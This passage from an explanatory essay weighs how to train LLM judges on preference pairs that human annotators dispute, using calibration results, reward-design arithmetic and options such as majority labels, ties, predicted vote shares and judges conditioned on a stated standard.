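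$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

B_m is a group of answers with similar confidence, N is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the group's average accuracy and confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Their own method, EpiCaR, also trains the model to answer "no" about its failed attempts, which STaR discards.

| Model | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, STaR | ECE, start | ECE, STaR | ECE, EpiCaR |
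|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |

Yeom and colleagues report that STaR consistently worsens calibration, but these figures show a large effect only for Qwen-3-4B, whose calibration error nearly tripled. The Llama models hardly changed in accuracy either, so they are a weak test. Self-training doesn't always damage calibration, since STaR reduced Qwen-3-4B's error from 0.364 to 0.099 on easier school mathematics problems.

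The filter in these experiments used correct answers, and the researchers say that subjective tasks remain untested. Even a well-calibrated judge may not represent disagreement well. Ni and colleagues point out that a model can correctly predict the choice of a 60% majority with full confidence and have no calibration error, while missing the other 40%.

EpiCaR's extra question could help if developers applied it to individual votes. On the necklace pair, a trace for the short answer would get three "yes" labels and two "no" labels, so training would pull the judge's confidence in it towards 60%. With a majority label, the same trace would always get "yes".

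### Options for contested pairs

**One option is to drop them.** This is simple and removes many labeling mistakes along with the disputes. *Rewarding Creativity* had several language models vote on pairs of stories and kept the pairs with high agreement, although models that agree may only share the same taste. A judge trained this way will still have to compare divisive responses when it is used, with no training on them.

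In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), training only on unanimous ratings reduced a language model's toxicity score by 0.039, compared with 0.158 for training on majority votes and 0.242 for training on every rating. Requiring unanimity presumably left much less data, which may explain part of the gap.

**One option is to train on the majority label.** A majority vote corrects many random labeling errors, gives the filter a single label, and works with every training method. It may also be the fairest simple rule for a product with one default style. But it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, and the same minority can be outvoted on every pair of a given type.

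**The judge could be allowed to declare ties.** Hong and colleagues note that a judge's verdicts can include "tie" or "unclear", though they use only two verdicts. The filter would need no other change, and the judge would no longer have to pick a winner when people disagree. However, a tie label wouldn't show whether people were indifferent or had conflicting preferences, and developers would have to decide which vote splits count as ties.

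With five votes, that decision is unreliable. If every 3–2 split is labeled a tie, a pair on which 80% of people prefer one response will still be labeled a tie about 26% of the time. A pair on which people are evenly divided will be given a winner 37.5% of the time.

The judge could **predict the share of people who prefer each response**. It would set out the case for each and end with an estimate such as "60% prefer the short answer". This keeps the direction and strength of the preference, and anyone who needs a single verdict can take the side above 50%. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when annotators systematically disagree, the recorded shares are a much better training target than any one vote. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) already uses this kind of target, training its reward model to flag privacy leaks from the fraction of annotators who flagged them.

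The details of the reward matter if each pair has only one vote. Suppose the judge predicts a share s for the short answer, and the penalty is the distance between s and a vote recorded as 1 or 0. If 60% of people vote for the short answer, the average penalty is

$$0.6(1-s)+0.4s=0.6-0.2s$$

Suppose three of five people prefer one response, and a judge is rewarded for predicting a share s that is close to a single person's vote, counted as 1 or 0. The average distance is lowest at s = 1, so the judge would learn to predict that everyone agrees with the majority. Squaring the distance moves the best prediction to 0.6. Standard GRPO undoes this because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the sampled predictions are close together, each vote moves the prediction by about the same amount. Three votes push it up and two push it down, which moves it towards 1 again. Developers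 can avoid the problem by rewarding closeness to the recorded share of several votes, or by leaving out the division.

**A judge can be conditioned on a standard or a group.** A judge told to favour brevity should choose the short answer, and one told to favour detail should choose the long one. This turns the contested pair into two ordinary pairs, each with a label that can be right or wrong. *JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends that judge training specify which attributes to prioritise and how to resolve trade-offs, partly because stated priorities are easier to audit. But someone still has to choose the standard. Most datasets don't record which one each annotator used, and inferring it from the vote would be another form of rationalisation.

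In *SimBench*, all five models tested predicted answers less well for specific groups than for the general population. The average drop ranged from 1.3 to 4.6 points on a scale where 100 is perfect, and reached 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. The test used the questions on which groups differed most, so the typical drop is probably smaller.

Predicting each person's labels raises a similar problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that these models are better at predicting people whose opinions are popular, and that more labels from a person made no significant difference. The people whom majority labels already exclude may therefore benefit least.

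### The case for a single verdict

Developers who want one verdict can reply that the judge is used to train another model, which has to send the user one answer. If the judge rates the long and short necklace answers as equally good, that model learns nothing from the comparison. Some disagreement is also due to error, and preserving it would teach the judge to justify misreadings.

Annotator error can explain many close votes. Suppose 80% of pairs have a clearly better response, but each annotator picks the worse one 10% of the time, and people are split 60/40 on the other 20% of pairs. With five votes per pair, 36% of the 3–2 splits would come from pairs with a clear answer. A judge trained to predict 60/40 on every 3–2 split would be too uncertain about more than a third of them.

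Ghafouri and colleagues propose handling disagreement according to its cause. They would exclude or downweight votes from people with no real opinion, rewrite unclear instructions, and keep both sides only where people hold stable, conflicting preferences.

A weaker objection to predicting shares is that developers need a usable training signal. A predicted 60/40 split still favours the short answer, and developers can weight it by its margin in training, so that it counts a fifth as much as a unanimous preference. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that learning the split needn't reduce accuracy, although nobody has shown this for a judge trained over several rounds on its own filtered reasoning.

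For the necklace pair, the most useful extra evidence would come from asking all five annotators to choose again and explain why. If the two who chose the long answer change their minds, the majority label is probably good enough. If they repeat their choice and explain that they wanted help deciding, the judge should learn both arguments and which readers each one suits.
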